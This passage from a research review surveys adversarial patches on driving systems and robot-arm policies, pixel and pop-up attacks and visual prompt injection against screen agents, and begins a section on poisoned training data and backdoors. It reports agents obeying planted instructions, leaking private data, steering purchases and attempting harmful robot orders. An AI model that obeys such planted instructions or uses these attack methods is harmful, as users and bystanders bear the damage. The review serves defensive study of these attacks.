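The evidence partly supports the idea that a modular system has more chances to catch an error than one large model. In Wang and colleagues' main test, the tracker made up for many of the detector's misses. In Guo and colleagues' test, there was little between perception and decision to catch an error. For GPT-4o, the rate was 40.3% when they asked what it saw and 37.4% when they asked what to do. For every model, the second rate was at least about three quarters of the first. Some of the difference between the two studies comes from the test itself, since a model shown a single photograph has no earlier frames to use.

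The number of stages probably matters less than whether any of them has independent information. A planner that receives a list without a pedestrian cannot detect the omission, however many modules follow it. The GPS rule worked because a patch on the road cannot change the route. TCP and NEAT both use a network that maps camera images to a planned path, but they resisted the steering attack because they had this outside check. A language-model system could also include an outside check.

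Adding more steps inside the model may help less. Fernandez and colleagues attribute 77% to 82% of the vulnerability to the image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers for the rest of the model. The description, explanation and recommendation all depend on the encoder's output, so they can be consistent with one another and all be wrong. Dolphins, for example, generated a fluent statement that the road ahead was clear. A written explanation could even make the error more convincing to a reader.

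Combining several models is only a partial remedy. When Fernandez and colleagues combined the three, the attacks still succeeded 58% to 64% of the time. Shared weaknesses may be one reason. Another is that voting helps only when each model is right more than half the time. If each of three models is fooled independently in 70% of frames, a majority of them is fooled in 78%.

The comparison between designs is indirect because none of these studies tested the same patch in the same scene on both a modular system and a language-model system.

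### How far simulation carries over to real cars

Simulation is good at establishing causes. Wong and colleagues could repeat the same drive with one rule switched off, which showed that the rule had kept the car in its lane. Wang and colleagues could let a car hit a simulated pedestrian, and could change only the brakes between runs. Such tests show that a particular kind of error, if it occurs, makes a particular system act wrongly.

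These results are much weaker evidence of how often the error would occur on a street. In the CARLA tests, a patch that ignored the simulator's lighting failed to stop TCP. The researchers first tried to model the effect of the lighting, then turned it off for the patch, so their successful attacks were not tested under realistic sun and shade. Printing also makes patches less effective. When Guo and colleagues tried their patches on four chat models in ten real scenes, the digital versions succeeded in 15 of 40 cases but the printed ones in only 8. Wang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by measuring detection rates on printed signs at a real roadside, although only on sunny days.

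Fernandez and colleagues cite earlier research to argue that weaknesses found in simulation reliably carry over to physical systems. The losses in printing suggest more caution about this claim, and their proposed next step is to test with physical displays on a closed course.

The simulated car may also differ from real ones. The driving systems in these tests relied on cameras, while many real vehicles could also check for a pedestrian with LiDAR, which has weaknesses of its own. Commercial software is secret, and its tracker settings, braking rules and maps may differ from those of open-source systems. Results that suggest little danger are uncertain too, because changing only the braking and tracker settings changed Wang and colleagues' results.

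## Robot experiments with altered camera views

A robot arm on a bench is cheaper and safer to test than a moving car, so several teams have tried their attacks on a real arm as well as in a simulator. Most attacked vision-language-action models (VLAs).

### What the attacker tries to change

OpenVLA, an openly available model that appears in most of these studies, controls an arm with seven numbers at each step. Three move the gripper through space, three rotate it, and the last opens or closes it. The model chooses each number from 256 evenly spaced values, which makes it a kind of classifier. But a wrong value may do no harm, because a neighbouring value produces almost the same movement. An attack matters only if it stalls the arm, pushes it off course or sends it somewhere else.

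Taowen Wang and colleagues, whose 2025 study defined the untargeted and targeted attacks on robots described earlier, therefore measure the size of the error as well as the number of failed tasks. For each number under attack, they compute

|*a* − *a*\*| / *d*,

where *a*\* is the correct value, *a* is the value the model chose, and *d* is the largest error that the arm's limits allow. They then average the results, so 0% means a correct movement and 100% the worst possible one.

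The experiments used patches with three goals. Some make the robot's movement as different as possible from the correct one, and others turn the gripper's path away from the right direction. Targeted patches force the number that controls the arm's movement in one direction to a value the attacker chooses. In the main tests this value was zero, which stops the arm from moving in that direction.

### Patches on a known model

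The simulated tests used LIBERO, a set of tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate or opening a drawer. It has four groups of ten tasks, and the arm attempted each task 50 times. The attacks targeted four versions of OpenVLA, each trained on one group. The researchers pasted the patch into the camera image where it covered neither the robot nor the objects. They counted an attempt as failed if the arm ran out of time.

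The researchers developed one set of patches on the OpenVLA version trained for LIBERO's long tasks and another on the general OpenVLA model, using recordings of real robots. They tested the second set on the same simulated tasks. The table shows average failure rates over the four task groups for attacks on the three numbers that move the gripper through space.

| Patch | Developed on a simulation-trained model | Developed on the general model |
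|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Random noise | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| Largest possible error | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong direction | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| No movement | 100% | 86.6% |

The random patch had little effect, so the presence of an odd object in the picture does not by itself explain the failures. Even small errors could cause a failure. The wrong-direction patches in the middle column caused an average error of 14.5% of the maximum, but an arm that is slightly off at every step can easily miss a handle.

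The patch did less harm when it stopped only one of the three rotations, apparently because many tasks don't need that rotation. The failure rate was then 67.6% in one setting and 58.6% in the other.

Several patches resembled the joints of a robot arm. Taowen Wang and colleagues suspect that the model misidentifies the patch as the robot's arm, because its training data showed a single robot from few angles. If so, the attack resembles the false offset in the lane-keeping example, because the controller would be correcting from the wrong gripper position.

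The researchers also tested a printed patch on a real arm with one fixed webcam. In 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects, the attack succeeded just over 43% of the time, compared with 100% in simulation. During successful attacks, the arm moved erratically, which could endanger someone nearby.

### Textured objects, short observations and black-box access

These attackers knew the model's weights, could study whole recordings of the task, and in simulation could keep the patch in the same place in every image. Studies in 2026 removed some of these advantages, but no study removed all of them.

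A flat patch looks different when the camera or object turns. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts the pattern on the surface of the object the robot handles, so the pattern stays in view as the object moves. The attacker must then supply or repaint that object, and in this study the attacker still knew the model.

OpenVLA had the highest failure rate, 96.7% on one group of tasks, compared with 15.6% without an attack. Across all four groups, it failed an average of 88.1% of the time under untargeted attacks and 90.5% under targeted ones. Painting the object a plain colour raised the failure rate by less than nine percentage points. In simulation, flat patches caused failure every time under fixed conditions, but only 67.4% of the time when the camera angle varied and 63.4% when the object rotated. Textured objects caused failure more than 80% of the time in all such tests.

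Textured objects had a similar advantage over ordinary flat patches on a real arm, though both attacks worked less often. Using 3D-printed objects and 100 trials per task, Chen and colleagues measured failure rates of about 67% for textured objects and 41% to 51% for flat patches. The flat-patch results are consistent with Taowen Wang and colleagues' 43%, although the robot and tasks were different.

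An attacker may also see only the beginning of a task. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the 2025 study, designed a patch from the first 10 to 40 camera frames. They left it in place for the rest of the task, which could last from 220 to 520 steps. With a patch designed from 10 frames, OpenVLA failed 58.7% of the simulated tasks on average, and with one designed from 30 frames it failed 81.0%. The 2025 methods caused average failure rates of only 55% to 59% with the same 30 frames.

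Waiting for more frames did not always help the attacker, because it left less of a short task to disrupt. The attacker still needed information from inside the model, such as which parts of the image it relied on.

The failure rates in the two studies may not be comparable, because the teams probably selected or counted trials differently. On the long tasks, one of the 2025 methods with 10 frames gave a failure rate of 12.0%, which is lower than the 46.3% OpenVLA had on those tasks without any attack in the 2025 study.

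Xiaofei Wang and colleagues tested a real robot arm on two tasks, with 50 trials per condition on each. A printed patch cut the success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other. These are the largest effects on hardware in this group of studies, but the conditions favoured the attack because the patch was on a rigid support facing an overhead camera.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a black-box attack, which does not require seeing inside the model. The attacker submits images and instructions and receives only the robot's planned movements. The patches look like ordinary pictures instead of coloured noise. In simulation, OpenVLA failed 86.0% of the time with patches developed for the simulated tasks and 79.3% of the time with patches developed on recordings of real robots. Another model, π0-FAST, failed every time.

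Having any picture in the scene caused part of this effect. An ordinary picture with no attack in it raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%. On the long tasks, the failure rate was 67% with the ordinary picture and 80% with the attack, so the attack itself added only 13 points.

The attack also needed many queries. The standard budget was 100 rounds of 2,048 queries, or 204,800 for one patch. NIST says recent attacks on image classifiers need fewer than 1,000. With 12,800 queries, the success rate was 49%. An outsider may never be able to query a robot's onboard model that many times. If the model is free to download, attackers can query it on their own computers, but they can then see its weights too.

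Han and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a real robot arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm froze when the printed patch came into view, continued when someone removed it, and froze again when it returned. The demonstration doesn't show how reliably the patch has this effect.

| Study | Average failure in simulation | Result on a real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
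| Taowen Wang and colleagues | 100% with the strongest patch | Attack succeeded in just over 43% | 100 over three tasks |
| Chen and colleagues | 88.1% on OpenVLA, untargeted | About 67% failure | 100 per task |
| Xiaofei Wang and colleagues | 81.0% with 30 frames | 88% and 92% failure, against 28% and 42% without a patch | 50 per condition for each of two tasks |
| Han and colleagues | 79.3% to 100%, black-box | Arm froze and resumed | Demonstration on one task |

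Unlike the driving attacks, attacks on VLAs have repeatedly changed what a complete machine does. The systems in these tests had no tracker to filter out errors and no route to check the movement against. But most of the figures count unfinished tasks, and a robot that fails a task hasn't necessarily hurt anyone. Rates of collision or excessive force would be more useful for judging the danger to people.

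### After the patch is gone

The frozen arm recovered as soon as the patch disappeared. An arm that has been moving wrongly may not recover, because it may have knocked over a cup or started making the compounding errors seen in imitation learning.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured it in LIBERO with OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA that plans eight steps at a time. Eight steps take 0.4 seconds. The researchers ran a task with a patch in the image, removed the patch at a chosen moment, and let the same model continue with normal images. They recorded

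*Q*(*s*, *H*) = the probability of finishing the task from state *s* within the remaining *H* steps, with no patch.

A low value could simply mean that the arm had made large errors, whatever their cause. To test this, Wu and colleagues ran the same tasks with errors of exactly the same size at each point but in random directions, and again with errors that always pointed the same way. They also tried a patch with random content. The table shows how many of the long tasks the robot still completed. Timing starts when the patch first clearly changes the planned movement.

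| What happened before the images returned to normal | Start of the effect | Two seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 100% | 100% |
| Patch with random content | 94.8% | 95.7% |
| Errors of equal size, random directions | 97.4% | 89.9% |
| Errors of equal size, one direction | 92.2% | 87.0% |
| Adversarial patch | 77.9% | 36.2% |

After two seconds, the gap between the attack and equally large artificial errors in one direction was about 51 percentage points. The size and persistence of the errors therefore do not explain most of the damage. Perhaps the attack's errors matter more because, unlike the artificial ones, they depend on what the arm is doing, such as closing the gripper around an object.

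The comparison is based on 77 simulated runs at the start and 69 at the later point. The patch was digital and stayed in a fixed position in the images from both cameras, including the one on the robot's wrist. A printed patch that moves in and out of view might do less lasting harm.

Wu and colleagues also trained a modified policy to take over while the patch was still visible. It raised the success rate on the long tasks from 7.7% to 47.4% when it took over after 0.4 seconds, but helped much less when it took over later. A monitor that takes several seconds to recognise an attack could therefore detect it correctly but too late to save the task.

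### Policies that generate movements by denoising

OpenVLA generates its movements one number at a time, as a chatbot generates words. Many newer policies start with a whole sequence of random numbers and refine it in several steps into a smooth movement, a process called denoising. The models π0 and π0.5 use a form of denoising called flow matching. Researchers disagree about whether denoising makes a robot harder to attack.

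The random start and repeated refinement may make the model harder to attack. The same image can lead to slightly different movements, and an attacker who wants to calculate a pixel's effect has to trace it through every refinement. However, every refinement uses the same camera image, so if the patch has corrupted the model's description of the scene, more steps may just make the wrong movement smoother.

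In the table, the single-frame version of Chen and colleagues' attack uses a texture designed from only one camera image, while the full version takes the whole movement into account. All figures are average failure rates in untargeted tests.

| Model | How it generates movements | No attack | Single-frame attack | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | One number at a time | 24.1% | 69.0% | 88.1% |
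| OpenVLA-OFT | Short sequence, without denoising | 4.7% | 63.5% | 76.0% |
| π0 | Denoising | 4.6% | 52.6% | 71.8% |
| π0.5 | Denoising | 2.8% | 45.4% | 69.3% |

The two denoising models have the lowest failure rates under attack, but OpenVLA is a poor comparison because it often fails even without one. OpenVLA-OFT is a better comparison because it does about as well as π0 when there is no attack. π0's failure rate was 11 percentage points lower than OpenVLA-OFT's under the weak attack and four points lower under the strong one. The denoising models were also harder to steer. In the targeted tests, π0.5's movements were on average about twice as far from the attacker's chosen movements as OpenVLA's were. Despite these differences, a robot that fails seven tasks in ten is not very robust.

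Textures developed on one model and tried on another gave similar results. Those developed on OpenVLA made OpenVLA-OFT fail 67% of the time on average but π0 only 40%, while those developed on π0 made OpenVLA-OFT fail only 43% of the time. Each family seems to be partly protected from attacks designed for the other, so π0's lower failure rate is not clear evidence that denoising helps. The protection may have little to do with denoising, because the families also differ in their underlying networks and training data.

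A low success rate can also mean that the attack didn't suit the model. In Han and colleagues' tests, the "no movement" attack from 2025 made OpenVLA fail 99.8% of the time, but π0-FAST only 58.0%. Their own attack then raised π0-FAST's failure rate to 100%, so judging a new design by attacks developed for an old one can be misleading. The result doesn't show that denoising policies are weak, because π0-FAST, despite its name, generates movements as a series of tokens rather than by denoising.

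Hume, a model that includes a denoising stage, provides more direct evidence. A patch that Xiaofei Wang and colleagues designed from 30 frames made Hume fail 82% to 86% of tasks in each group, slightly more on average than OpenVLA. Denoising seems to make some attacks harder without stopping an attacker who designs for it. A fair test would compare two policies that differ only in how they generate movements.

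### When a robot cannot see the hazard

A general-purpose language model that controls a robot can refuse a dangerous order, a safeguard that VLAs generally lack. Robocurve, an independent group that evaluates robots, tested this in September 2026 with the RoboHarm benchmark. According to the Chinese news report *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (凤凰网, 2026), each of three models received five harmful orders 20 times while controlling a real two-armed robot with normal video.

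GPT-6 Astra attempted the harmful action in 97% of trials. When told to stab "the thing that is not bread", which was a baby doll, it tried in 19 of 20 trials and succeeded in 17. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 20% of the orders, attempted 80% and completed 34%. MolmoAct2, a vision-language-action model (VLA), never refused but completed only 6%. Attempt rates are therefore a poor guide to completed harm, and a robot can look safe only because it lacks the skill to carry out a harmful order.

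Robocurve's next study, RoboSpoof, examined what happens to refusals when the video is wrong. *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from November, describes tests of five models: two from OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol), two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5) and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Each controlled a real robot with two arms and three cameras. After every action, the model received new images and chose what to do next.

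The five orders were to stab an object that was a baby doll, lower an electrical socket into water, pour water into a toaster, mix bleach with ammonia, and make someone a drink from a bottle labelled as bleach. The researchers considered refusal the correct response to all five. They tested each model with clear video, video with every frame blurred, and video altered to make the hazards look harmless. The real objects stayed in place, but in the altered video apples replaced the doll and the socket, a cooking pot replaced the toaster, and the bottles of chemicals had the labels of ordinary drinks.

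| Video | Trials | Attempts at the harmful task | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 300 | 81 | 27% |
| Blurred | 300 | 263 | 88% |
| Hazards replaced | 300 | 291 | 97% |

With clear video, most models refused to stab the doll. They attempted it in 85% of trials when the video was blurred, and always made the attempt when an apple replaced the doll. They attempted the drink order in 97% of trials with blurred video and 100% with a false label. The wording of that order did not change, so the difference came from what the models could see.

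The last row mainly shows that the false images were convincing, since a model shown an apple and a knife has no reason to refuse. To insert such images, an attacker would need access to the video between the camera and the model. Blurred video instead tests how a model responds when it can detect that its view is poor. It could stop or ask for a better view, but most of the models carried on.

A greasy lens or poor light could have a similar effect to blur added by an attacker, though someone still has to give the dangerous order. They might do so by mistake, for example by asking for a drink without noticing which bottle is on the table.

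Gemini 4 Argon was more careful than the other four models. It attempted 45% of the tasks with blurred video, while the others attempted 97% to 100%. With replaced video, it attempted 85%. If the trials were evenly divided, each model had 60 per condition, and the other four must have attempted all 240 of their trials with replaced video. Gemini would also account for 24 of the 28 additional attempts made with replaced video compared with blurred video. The other models attempted tasks almost as often when the video was simply blurred as when it was replaced with footage carefully made to deceive them.

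The even split would give only 12 trials for each combination of model, task and video, so differences on individual tasks are uncertain. The 27% attempt rate with clear video also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. If GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had attempted harmful orders as often as in RoboHarm, those two alone would have made about 106 attempts with clear video, but all five models together made 81.

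The tests put no one in danger because the bottles and cups were empty and the socket had no power. A model that noticed this in the clear video might reasonably have judged the task harmless, which would make some of the 81 attempts less worrying. Another AI model judged whether each trial counted as an attempt, and the researchers did not separately check where the objects ended up. Antipov notes that the percentages therefore describe the models' decisions, not the chance of an injury.

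A study with a different design also supports the main finding that refusal depends on recognising the hazard. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models six everyday scenarios, first as text and then as the controller of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in text, but as robot controllers they often misunderstood their surroundings. The small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers chose scenarios that would bring out failures, so this rate is weak evidence of how often such failures would happen in ordinary use. But the study shows that a model can pass a written safety test and still do something dangerous because it has misunderstood its surroundings.

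Robocurve's researchers want robots to have a safeguard that makes the model stop when it lacks information, even if the user insists that it continue. This would help against blur, but not against replaced video, which looks clear.

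## Experiments on agents that read computer screens

An attacker can sometimes target a screen agent just by uploading a picture to a website, because the agent's next screenshot will contain whatever the site displays. To show a robot false video, the attacker must tamper with the feed between its camera and its model.

### From screenshot to click

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a web agent turns a screenshot into a click. The agent's program gives the model the screenshot, the user's request and a list of the clickable parts of the page, each with a label such as a number. The model writes a reply that may include reasoning. The program searches the reply for a command such as "click 21", discards the rest, and clicks the part of the page with that label.

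The labels can change whenever the page does, so a product that is number 3 on one visit may be number 5 on the next. Some agents use no labels and output the coordinates of a point instead.

Even an honest online shop may show photos from a dozen sellers and a few advertisements on one page, and the model receives all of them as one picture. Anthropic counts every webpage, embedded document and advertisement as a possible route for malicious instructions.

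### Altered pixels and visible instructions

Researchers have used such images in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is to add an adversarial perturbation, which changes the pixels of a photo of headphones, for example, in ways a person would hardly see. To calculate these changes, the attacker needs the weights of the target model or of a model similar enough for the attack to transfer.

The other is visible content, such as a fake button or a written order in a pop-up. The model reads the screen correctly but treats a stranger's text as if the user had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, or visual prompt injection when the text appears on the screen. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, though knowing what the user asked for can help. Better vision might protect an agent from some altered pixels, but it would only make the written order easier to read.

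### One altered image on a web page

In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested both on three websites set up for experiments: a shopping site, a classified-ads site and a discussion forum. In their 200 tasks, the attacker is an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller who wants the agent to leave a positive comment on a product. For the pixel attacks, the attacker could alter only one image, which covered less than 5% of the page, and could change each pixel value by at most 16/256 of the brightness range. Each test began on the page with the attacker's content, so the results don't account for the chance that an agent never comes across it.

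The highest attack success rate, 67%, was against an agent that used two models. A small open model wrote a caption for each picture, and GPT-4V, whose weights are secret, received the captions along with the screenshot. The attacker knew the small model's weights and altered the image so that its caption contained a false message. When GPT-4o replaced GPT-4V, the rate fell to 31%, although 92% of the captions still contained the message.

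When the agent contained no open model, the attacker had to design the image using other vision models. The attack then succeeded 19% of the time if GPT-4o wrote its own captions and 10% if it used no captions. Written instructions in the seller's text worked on GPT-4o 40% of the time. The 67% success rate therefore mostly reflects the danger of adding a weak, public component to a stronger agent.

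The transfer attack also succeeded more often when the picture filled more of the screenshot. In a simplified test, with other text describing the original picture, success ranged from 13% for a small picture in a large screenshot to 38% for a larger picture in a small one. Wu and colleagues suggest that mobile apps may therefore be more vulnerable.

Some agents use extra computation to check their own work. In one design, a second model reviews what the agent did and, if it rejects the result, writes comments for another attempt. In another, the agent proposes several actions and a second model scores them. Wu and colleagues tested both designs with GPT-4o and the open captioning model, varying whether the agent's model or the second model received the false captions.

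| Design | Only the acting model deceived | Both deceived | Only the checking model deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 31% | – | – |
| Review and second attempt | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| Search among scored actions | 26% | 38% | 8% |

The check helped when it used clean captions. With false captions, the reviewer approved more of the wrong actions and rejected some harmless attempts with comments that led the agent towards the attacker's goal. The differences are modest, since five percentage points is about ten tasks in 200, but they were in the same direction in both designs. As with the driving agents that compared their path with a GPS route, a check needs information that the attacker can't alter.

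### Patches on the desktop and in social media

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked the model that chooses the agent's actions, without going through captions. The agents they tested controlled a Windows computer and used versions of Llama 3.2 Vision, whose weights are public. The altered patch covered about a seventh of the screen and was part of either a desktop background or a picture in a social media post.

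The attack was meant to make the model write out one of two complete harmful programs for the agent to run. One exhausted the computer's memory, and the other opened a pornographic website. The researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the output matched the intended program exactly.

The table gives the range of success rates across both programs and, except in the last row, both patch positions. A language model can either always pick the most probable next piece of text or choose randomly among the probable ones, and random choice makes an exact match harder.

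| Patch and test | Most probable text | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Made for one request and screen, tested on the same | 100% | 100% |
| Same patch, new requests | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| Same patch, new screens | 0% | 0% |
| Made for 12 requests and 12 screens, tested on new ones | 100% | 75–90% |
| Also with different software to label the screen | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| Social media post on a new screen, after the agent found its own way to the site | 42–67% | 38–45% |

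A patch made for a single screen did not work on any other, but designing it for a dozen screens largely fixed this. Patches transferred less well to new models than to new screens. One patch made for three Llama models worked on each of them at least 92% of the time but did not transfer effectively to a fourth model from the same series.

The experiments also used simplified conditions, in which no icon covered the patch on the desktop and the attacker's post was always first in the feed. Aichberger and colleagues point out that a patch could spread like a computer worm if it made agents share the post that contains it, but they did not test this.

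### Steering a purchase

Sellers have a more ordinary motive: getting agents to buy their product instead of a competitor's. A filter for harmful actions would probably miss this manipulation, because the user did ask the agent to buy something.

Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, built a mock shop in which the agent had to choose one of five similar products. With normal photos, agents built on four open models chose the target product 20.7% of the time, about the same as chance. After the researchers altered the target's photo by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, the rate was 83.7%. The attack increased the model's attention weights on the photo, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the output. The attacker controlled neither the product's position nor which products appeared beside it. On an imitation accommodation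 site with eight listings, the same method raised the rate from 11.2% to 50.5%.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) tested agents on a request to buy the cheapest item, which has a right answer, unlike a choice between similar shirts. Each of the 200 test screens showed one cheap item and one expensive one. Two agents built on open models chose the expensive item about 80% of the time under attack, compared with 4% without an attack. In 45% of the successful attacks that the researchers inspected, the agent mentioned the high price and then justified it, for instance by calling the item a better-value package. However, the attacker knew the layout of the screen, which a real seller may not know.

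Han and colleagues used a stricter measure than the model's reply. They counted an attack as successful only when the browser clicked the attacker's item in a task where the agent had chosen something else without the attack. They tested six open models on 2,250 tasks across 13 public websites and a test shop. They swapped the pictures inside their own browser, so the public sites never received the attack images. The attack succeeded in 91.9% of cases on page arrangements that the researchers had used to design the image. On new arrangements of the public sites, the rate was about 2 to 8 percentage points lower.

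The best earlier attack in the same comparison, Chameleon, had a success rate of only 17.4%. Qian and Kang cite a rate of up to 84.5% from Chameleon's original study, and Seip and Hein measured 31.1% in their shop, about ten percentage points more than with no attack. Both teams adapted Chameleon to their own tests, which may explain part of the drop. Han and colleagues attribute much of it to the changing labels. Chameleon is designed to produce one fixed reply, such as "click 3", but number 3 may be a different product when the page layout changes.

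Agents rarely corrected the wrong choice later. One agent made the wrong click in 90.0% of runs and completed the purchase or booking in 86.9%. Most of the interrupted runs ended because of loading errors, blocking pop-ups or login pages. The agent received a new screenshot at every step, but the wrong product's page may not have shown any sign of a mistake.

### How far pixel attacks reach beyond open models

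All three shopping attacks require the weights of at least one model. Han and colleagues found that images made for one model worked on closely related models 81% to 94% of the time, but on models from other families only 5% to 24% of the time. Seip and Hein tested four models that other developers had made by further training the open models. Three were about as vulnerable as the originals, and the fourth chose the target product in 35% to 58% of cases.

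The evidence on models with secret weights is mixed. Seip and Hein's images had almost no effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano. Qian and Kang had more success with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which chose the expensive item 35% to 41% of the time, compared with 2% without an attack. Their test was easier for the attacker because it used only two items in a known layout and required a single reply instead of a whole task. The models were also older. For now, pixel attacks look like a serious problem for companies that build agents on open models, but the risk to everybody else is much less certain.

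### Pop-ups that agents click

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) added clickable pop-ups to the screens of agents built on five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attack did not require access to the models' weights. Most people would have recognised the pop-ups as suspicious and ignored them, but the agents clicked them at 86% of the steps where one was present. The rate was about 93% in desktop tasks and 73% on websites.

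Clicking a pop-up only wasted a step, but that was often enough to make the agent fail the task. An agent based on GPT-4-Turbo normally completed 52% of a set of easy desktop tasks within the 15-step limit, but only 8% with the pop-ups. On websites, where many tasks take fewer than five steps, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 63.9% to 45.8%.

Agents clicked blank pop-ups less than 4% of the time, so the clicks depended on the wording. By default, the text referred to the user's own request, which a real advertiser would rarely know, so the 86% is close to a worst case. When Zhang and colleagues replaced this reference with a guess based on what was on the screen, the click rate fell from 93% to 54% for desktop agents that used only screenshots, from 92% to 34% for desktop agents that also received labels, and from 62% to 8% on websites.

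A rate per step can also understate the risk over a whole task. In one variant, the agent clicked at 10.4% of steps but at least once in 44% of tasks. On a real site, one click might be enough to start a download.

### VPI-Bench

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents carry a malicious task through to the end. It uses 306 test cases built on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email service. Each test case contains visible instructions for a task the user never requested, such as sending a private file to a stranger. The attacker doesn't know the user's request or which agent will read the page.

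The benchmark separates agents that control a whole computer from those that work only in a browser. The table shows first the share of cases in which the agent attempted the malicious task, then the share in which it completed the task. Three language models judged each case by majority vote, and their verdicts matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completion.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messages | Email |
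|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole computer** | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 48 / 32% | 59 / 37% | 19 / 17% | 59 / 46% | 39 / 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 6 / 4% | 18 / 12% | 1 / 0% | 54 / 51% | 46 / 45% |
| **Browser only** | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 100 / 97% | 100 / 84% | 100 / 97% | 80 / 77% | 57 / 50% |
| GPT-4o | 100 / 88% | 100 / 84% | 95 / 49% | 67 / 60% | 45 / 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 / 100% | 100 / 98% | 100 / 97% | 23 / 17% | 42 / 37% |
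| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 97% | 100 / 84% | 95 / 84% | 87 / 73% | 57 / 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 / 74% | 98 / 86% | 100 / 88% | 63 / 53% | 50 / 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 / 79% | 100 / 75% | 100 / 83% | 80 / 70% | 57 / 42% |

Sonnet 3.7 was tested as both a browser agent and a computer agent. On the imitation Amazon site, it completed every malicious task as a browser agent but only 32% as a computer agent. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to the protections that Anthropic built into its computer-use system, but the comparison is weak evidence for this. On the messaging site, the browser agent completed 17% of the malicious tasks and the computer agent 46%. The two groups of agents also faced different cases, and browser agents could read the instructions in the page's code as well as on the screen.

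Agents were much more likely to attempt a malicious task when it fitted the user's request. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in 17% when the user asked it to summarize them. An instruction to send something probably stands out less when the agent is already sending messages.

### Newer models

The models in these two studies date from 2024 and 2025, and agents already differed widely in how often attacks on them succeeded. In *RedTeamCUA*, a 2026 benchmark with 864 cases, planted instructions succeeded 42.9% of the time against an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6% of the time against OpenAI's Operator. Some agents tried to follow the planted instructions far more often than they managed to carry them out, with attempt rates as high as 92.5%. A more capable agent could therefore be more dangerous if it were no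 better at resisting planted instructions.

Resistance has improved a great deal since then, at least in Anthropic's models. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, gives these success rates for attackers:

| Model | Browser, no extra safeguards | Browser, with safeguards | Computer use, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.4% | 7.4% | 18–20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4% | 4.1% | 12–14% |
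| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.7% | 0% | 0.4% |

Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of the Opus 5.5 model in the RoboSpoof tests, had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. If each scenario was one independent trial, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%. Anthropic's system card, the safety report for the model, lists resistance to prompt injection in coding, computer use and browser use as the largest gain in its tests of agents.

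An attacker can usually try more than once. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that within 200 attempts the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would pass 78.6% within ten attempts, so some situations must be much harder to exploit than others. The Decoder reports that in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5.

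All these figures are for planted instructions, so they are poor evidence of how well the same models would resist altered pixels. They also give little reason for confidence in agents that use older or open models.

### Actions that can wait, and actions that can be undone

A screen agent can wait for the user to confirm an action such as a payment. A car or a robot arm in motion often can't wait, since a car that has just lost sight of a pedestrian may have two seconds to recover. Cao and colleagues also propose stricter permissions for agents. Operating systems would distinguish an agent's actions from the user's and require extra verification before an agent does something like delete files.

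Undoing an agent's actions is less dependable. A user can take an item out of the basket or restore a deleted file from a backup, but can't recall a bank statement the agent has already sent to a stranger. About three quarters of the cases in VPI-Bench involve a leak of private information.

Confirmation also works only if the user can recognise the mistake. In the steered purchases, the confirmation page would show a real product at its real price. In Qian and Kang's test, the user would catch the error only if they knew the shop also sold a cheaper product.

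## Training experiments with poisoned images and robot demonstrations

The attacks on road signs, robot arms and screen agents described so far exploit weaknesses in models trained on data that no one had tampered with. An attacker who can alter the training data can create a new weakness and choose what triggers it. The attacker can do this slowly, over many updates, but most experiments on images and robots mix the poisoned examples into a single round of training.

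### How a backdoor hides

If poisoned examples make up a fraction α of the training data, ordinary training minimises

(1 − α) × (average loss on clean examples) + α × (average loss on poisoned examples).

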